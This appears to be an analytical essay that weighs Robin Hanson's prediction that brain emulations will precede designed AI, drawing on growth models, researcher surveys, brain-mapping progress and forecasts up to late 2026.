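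Readers also doubted that the Greeks could have done it. One said that Britain and its neighbours had cheap coal and the joint-stock company, which Greece lacked. Another said that early engineers had no iron that could safely hold steam under pressure, and that most inventions appear soon after they become affordable. If that is right, the timing of past revolutions was less accidental than Armstrong supposed.

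The origin of farming may also support Hanson's model. A reader noted that after some two million years of hunting, people invented farming independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years. Armstrong agreed that this would strengthen the model. Others attributed this timing to the end of the last ice age, which would mean that the date of farming depended on the climate, as in Armstrong's first example.

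The test may only measure how much evidence a model has. One reader counted about 25 cases for Moore's law and four for Hanson. Armstrong answered that Hanson's model includes Moore's law and so has at least as much data. But Hanson fitted his 1998 curves to world product, and mentioned computer hardware only to show that something can double every year or two. The relevant data for predicting another jump are the past jumps, and the table above has at most three. The reader's count therefore explains much of the difference between the two verdicts, though counting cases would not have revealed the assumptions about climate, coal or brain anatomy.

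The hardest objection to answer came from a reader, who wrote that if a counterfactual is plausible only because the critic says so, the same is true of the whole argument. Armstrong answered that the model's defenders must then give up the model, show that it rules the counterfactual out, or show that the counterfactual would not have had the claimed effect, and that any of these moves the debate forward. His answer justifies using the test to organise a disagreement, but it does not justify the word "fails".

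### Hanson's own evidence

Hanson does not seem to have replied to Armstrong directly. The closest thing to a reply is his blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, which compares the model with archaeological evidence. Many researchers had believed that human behaviour changed abruptly about 50,000 years ago, but Hanson's list does not include such a revolution. He predicted instead that growth sped up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed 5,000 years ago. He cited as support stone-tipped spears from South Africa that were 200,000 years older than expected, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan full of objects typical of much later sites.

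This evidence weakens the claim that Hanson missed a revolution. But it is hard to reconcile with his 1998 paper, which described the switch to farming as sharp and only the switch to industry as gradual. It also doesn't answer Armstrong, who asked whether the dates could have been different, not whether Hanson had described the past correctly. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* raises a broader doubt that better archaeology would not remove. It accepts that past cases can correct a known bias, such as people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take, but finds no reason to trust extrapolated trends in general.

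### Emulations or designed AI

Even if the model is right and the economy starts doubling every month this century, that would not show that emulations came first. In the 2008 essay, Hanson argued that only a remedy for the shortage of human labour could speed up the whole economy that much, because wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. Factories can produce machine workers faster than families can raise human ones, computing gets cheaper faster than the economy grows, and a bigger computer industry would improve its products faster still. These arguments apply equally to designed AI. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* reports that growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour very effectively, and emulations and designed AI are both capital.

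Hanson argued for emulation separately, and called it "my guess". He connected it to the shape of the jump in only one remark, which compared the tasks machines can do to a rising sea, and human jobs to land. If machines improve task by task, the water creeps inland. If much of the land is a flat plateau, a small further rise floods it all at once. He expected such a plateau if the cheapest smart machines were emulations, since they would be about as good as humans at most tasks.

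A very sudden jump in growth might therefore count slightly in favour of emulations. But a designed AI with broad abilities could take over a wide range of human jobs just as quickly, and economists would see the evidence only after the jump had begun.

If growth doesn't jump, that won't settle which comes first either. Emulations could still arrive before designed AI but affect growth less than Hanson expected, or both could arrive centuries late. Armstrong's example of the hibernating ancestors shows why growth data can't help. The record of hunting, farming and industry would be the same whether brains were easy to slice, which could have brought emulations decades before designed AI, or too delicate to slice, which could have ruled emulations out.

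## How reliable the claim was when made, and how it stands in 2026

Since the history of growth can't show which kind of machine will come first, Hanson's prediction depends on how well he judged two fields of research. Outcomes tend to seem obvious once people know them, so Armstrong and colleagues advise assessors to judge a forecast using only what the forecaster could have known. They did this for the Dartmouth proposal and concluded that its forecasts, which proved badly wrong, would have looked like the most reliable available at the time. Hanson made his strongest statement of the claim in mid-2016, more than six years before ChatGPT was released.

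### Hanson as a forecaster in 2016

Armstrong and colleagues use the psychologist James Shanteau's list of conditions under which experts judge well. Experts do better when a task repeats, when it can be split into parts, when they agree about what they are looking at, and above all when they soon find out if they are wrong. Hanson's prediction met few of these conditions. He was predicting a one-time event, and he will get no feedback until either brain emulation or designed AI arrives. Many AI researchers disagreed with him, as he acknowledged in 1994.

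Hanson did better at splitting the problem into parts. For emulation, he considered computers, scanning and cell models separately. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) divides the problem in much the same way and adds a simulated body and environment. For designed AI, he asked specialists how far their subfields had come instead of asking when it would arrive. Armstrong and colleagues recommend splitting problems up because experts who guess badly can often design a simple model that predicts well.

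Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh also give credit for a good forecasting record and for making predictions clear enough to be proved wrong. It was too early to judge Hanson's predictions about emulation, so he had no record on the subject, but he did bet on it with Joshua Fox. The two agreed to settle the bet when machines with human-level general intelligence control more computing power than ordinary humans do, counting human brains as computers. If emulation-based machines control most of the machines' computing power, Fox will pay Hanson whatever $3,000 invested in a US stock index on the day of the bet is then worth. Otherwise Hanson will pay Fox.

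They will classify a borderline machine by asking whether it is closer to a copy of one brain's connections or to the general algorithms in AI journals. This test is looser than the claim in Hanson's book, since a machine that borrowed heavily from the brain without copying any particular person's might win him the bet. The odds were even, so he only needed to believe that emulations were more likely than not to come first. He was far more confident in *Researcher returns diminish*.

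Hanson argued that brain emulation would come first because intricately adapted systems such as cities, languages and legal codes are usually easier to modify than to replace, and the human mind is among the most intricate of them. This outside-view argument favours copying brains only if designed AI has no other way to acquire the same detail.

Hanson's background also makes his claim somewhat more credible. He worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, at Lockheed and then at NASA, though he had no comparable experience in neuroscience. The 2014 paper offers only weak evidence that such experience doesn't help. It reports that experts' dates for AI varied about as much as non-experts', with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years, but Grace noticed that the public dataset did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column about how each prediction was reached.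 Its "expert authority" label covered both experts who trusted their intuition and outsiders who relied on experts, and some people, including Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, ended up in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. Researchers who worked specifically on general AI placed 54 per cent of their predictions between 10 and 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent for other AI researchers. He called the data "incredibly sparse", but they suggest that predictions vary a good deal with who makes them.

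The distinction between grind and insight is a harder problem for Hanson, because any new ideas that designed AI needs might come early. He avoided this problem by treating AI research as slow, steady work whose pace he could measure.

### Where the centuries come from

Hanson began measuring AI progress in 2012, at a conference on probability in AI. The demonstration that most impressed him was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated 27 per cent of its sentences as true and 8 per cent as describing something that stood out in the video. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that in twenty years his area had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human-level ability, without noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues with twenty years' experience roughly agreed. Over the next five years he put the question to about 15 people in all, at workshops, talks and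 private events.

To turn an answer into a forecast, he divided twenty years by the share covered. Five per cent gives 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years, and ten per cent gives 20 ÷ 0.10 = 200 years. These totals include the twenty years already past. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers, among them these:

| Year | Researcher | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Total years implied |
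|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | analogical reasoning | 5% | 400 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | knowledge representation | 10% | 200 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | natural language processing | 20% | 100 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | constraint satisfaction | already past human level | none |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | robotic grasping | under 1% | over 2,000 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | constraint reasoning | 10% | 200 |
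| 2016 | Henry Kautz | language | 10% | 200 |

In AI Impacts' later analysis, *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, the median answer implies human-level AI 372 years after 2020. An answer of 5 per cent progress in 20 years, given in 2012, produces the same figure, since it implies 400 years in total, of which 20 had passed by 2012 and another 8 by 2020.

A careful reader could have seen weaknesses in the survey at the time. Hanson asked people he happened to meet, and one of them, Timothy Meese, studied human vision. Faltings thought programs had already passed human level at constraint satisfaction twenty years earlier, and Kautz thought they were at human level then and had since passed it. But Rossi, whose subfield sounds nearly the same, thought twenty years of work had covered a tenth of the distance to human level.

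The evidence for a steady pace was also weakening. In 2014 Dollar reported that progress in robotic grasping was accelerating. In July 2015 David Kelley, an expert in big data, reported acceleration over the previous two or three years, and in April 2016 Kautz reported it over the previous five years of language research. Meese and Rossi reported a slowdown. By the end of the survey, four people had described progress as speeding up, three as steady and two as slowing down.

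### The same question in a larger survey

In 2016 AI Impacts put nearly the same question to machine-learning researchers and used 107 of their answers. The results below count from 2020:

| Who answered | Answers | Median years to human level | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years in the subfield | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| Everyone | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| At least 10 years in the subfield | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
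| At least 20 years in the subfield | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| Hanson's own survey | about 15 | 372 | 2392 |

If emulations take a century from 2016, designed AI comes first in every row of the table except the last two. The table includes a row for the most experienced researchers because Hanson suggested in 2020 that his longer forecast might come from asking only people with twenty years in their field. Experience explains part of the gap, but that group's figure of 142 years is still far from 372, and it comes from eight people.

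AI Impacts offers two explanations for the effect of experience. Newcomers may overrate recent progress, or most of the progress may be recent, in which case a veteran's average includes many slow years that a newcomer never saw. The second explanation fits the finding that 67 per cent of respondents reported acceleration. In Hanson's favour, the larger survey covered only machine-learning researchers, so it left out subfields such as analogical reasoning, where progress may have been slower.

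Critics object that the extrapolation leaves out the cause of past progress. The computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold in the twenty years before Hanson's survey, so progress at the same pace for 372 years would require that growth to continue too. If a dollar buys ten times as much computation every 7.7 years, and spending grows with the world economy at 3.5 per cent a year, the largest project would end up with about 10^53 times its initial computing power, which is more than physics allows.

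If Hanson replied that researchers lack ideas rather than hardware, designed AI would depend on new insights, and extending a trend is a poor way to predict when those will come. Progress can also look small for a long time and then reach its goal quickly. Savings that grow by 10 per cent a year take about 24 years to go from a tenth of a target to the whole of it, even if the first tenth took two centuries.

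Hanson could not have consulted the larger survey when he wrote his book, and the weaknesses in his own survey did not show that he was wrong. In 2016 it was reasonable for him to bet on emulations at even odds, but not to say that they would come first even if they took many centuries. That second claim relied on a few answers, from people he had met, that differed by a factor of twenty or more.

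### Designed AI in late 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Armstrong and his co-authors had used the hypothesis as their example of a problem for which nobody could predict when it would be solved. According to Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that the proof had passed several checking programs.

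The proof came sooner than forecasters expected. It settled one of the Millennium problems, a famous set of hard questions in mathematics, and skilled forecasters had given only a 10 per cent chance that another of them would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. This surprise supports the 2014 paper's warning about predicting insight, but it counts against Hanson's forecast, which depends on the ideas behind designed AI arriving slowly.

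Machines can now help find such ideas. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Mathematicians have not yet worked out how many new ideas the proof contains. Some of the proof may be grind on a scale no human could manage, which would fit Armstrong and colleagues' remark that grind and insight differ only in degree.

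The proof also counts against Hanson's assumption that training is no shortcut, since nobody programmed Claude's mathematical ability by hand. Through training, language models also absorb from human writing much of the detail that Hanson thought only a copied brain would inherit. A single model that can write, program and do mathematics makes it harder to believe that each subfield needs its own discoveries before it can advance. Cardie's answer, one of the more optimistic, implied that language processing would reach human level in about 2093.

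However, Hanson's prediction has not failed yet, because it is about paid work, and designed AI cannot yet do most jobs more cheaply than people. Williams thinks the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) quotes a description of AI's effect on programming as a "magnitude-9 earthquake", but concludes that the year's evidence has not settled the debate over how near general AI is.

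### Brains mapped and brains simulated

Brain emulation has also advanced, though it started far behind designed AI. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) found large gains since 2008 in recording brain activity, mapping brain structure and running brain models. Researchers have complete wiring maps, or connectomes, of the roundworm *C. elegans* and of several adult fruit flies. They have also imaged whole brains of larval zebrafish and are correcting the resulting maps, but nobody has a connectome of a mouse.

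Designed AI that traces neurons through microscope images, together with faster microscopes, cut the cost of mapping one neuron from an estimated $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

Brain simulations are less advanced than brain maps. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum post, the best model of a whole animal is BAAIWorm, which reproduces the basic movements of *C. elegans*. It cannot learn, because its connections have fixed strengths, and it does not copy any particular worm. Models of the fly's brain reproduce the activity of some known circuits. Researchers have also run networks approaching the size of a human brain, but these use simplified neurons and do not copy any particular person's brain.

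A wiring map lacks much of what an emulation needs. Electron microscopes show which cells touch but reveal little about the receptors and other molecules that determine how strongly one cell affects another. Recordings of a living brain could fill some of this gap, but no method has captured the individual signals of more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Nobody knows how to infer the missing behaviour from structure alone. Zanichelli and colleagues also consider it an open question how much glia and signalling chemicals matter, so the doubts that Alexander raised about cell models in 2016 remain unresolved.

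Learning may be the hardest thing to emulate. The rules by which connections change over hours and days depend on genes, hormones, sleep and drugs. Researchers cannot watch the same connections change at high resolution in a living brain, because the best imaging methods destroy the tissue. An emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes.

The worm C. elegans is a useful test of the 2014 paper's view that emulation mostly requires sustained work rather than new ideas. It has only about 300 neurons, and its wiring has been public for nearly forty years, yet nobody has made a faithful emulation of it. That suggests an idea is missing, though it may also reflect a lack of effort, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Hanson's assumption about where the money would go was badly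 wrong, as companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI.

A human emulation would also have trouble meeting Hanson's threshold of being cheaper than a human worker. According to the forum post, one would need an estimated 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run. Even at five times human speed, the post's upper estimate, work that takes a human an hour would cost at least $4,000. Better hardware would reduce this, but it would also make designed AI cheaper.

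### Current forecasts

Maximilian Schons, who worked on the 2025 report, estimates that the first human emulation could come by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, if researchers first emulate a brain of under a million neurons. He calls this optimistic and says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, he says he took up emulation mainly to limit the risks from advanced AI, but is now less certain it will help because AI is developing so fast.

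Another date for emulation, 2064, comes from Sandberg's 2014 simulation, not from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). An earlier version of the model, using different data on computer prices, gave 2059. In *Computing cost floor soon*, Hanson complained that Sandberg's formula makes the cost of computing stop falling too soon. But hardware now looks like a smaller obstacle than in the simulation. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the shortage of biological data a more fundamental obstacle.

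Most forecasts for designed AI are earlier. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that prediction markets and models based on computing power centre on the 2030s. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, from 2023, the median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task is 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The median for the automation of all jobs is 2116, a century after Hanson's book, so a reader who trusts that figure could still think the race between brain emulation and designed AI is close. But that figure is weak evidence, because it was 2164 in the survey a year earlier.

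Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, came closer to asking whether brain emulation or designed AI would come first. In early 2025 they surveyed 67 experts about computers with subjective experience. The median forecasts gave a 20 per cent chance of such a machine by 2030 and 50 per cent by 2050. The experts thought a brain simulation was the machine most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected the first conscious machine to be a machine-learning system. The survey was about consciousness, not ability at work, and it probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously.

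Hanson has made a second bet, against Matthew Barnett, that brain emulations will come before general AI built from scratch. Barnett asked forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus who would win, in a question titled *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. In autumn 2024, 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3 per cent chance. They also gave him a 1 per cent chance of winning another bet, that OpenAI's GPT models would earn less than $1 billion from customers before 2025.

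Hanson's more recent statements are mostly about when the next transformation will come, not which machine will bring it. His clearest retreat is still *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, in which he accepted that computers might do most mental work before emulations arrive. In a later post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects the economy to enter its next transition "in the next few centuries", whereas he once expected emulations within about a century. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he compared emulations with language models and discussed the prospect of full human-level AI in 60 to 90 years and of a pause in innovation lasting several centuries. Such a pause would delay both emulations and designed AI, and if it began soon, whichever was closer to completion would be more likely to arrive before it.
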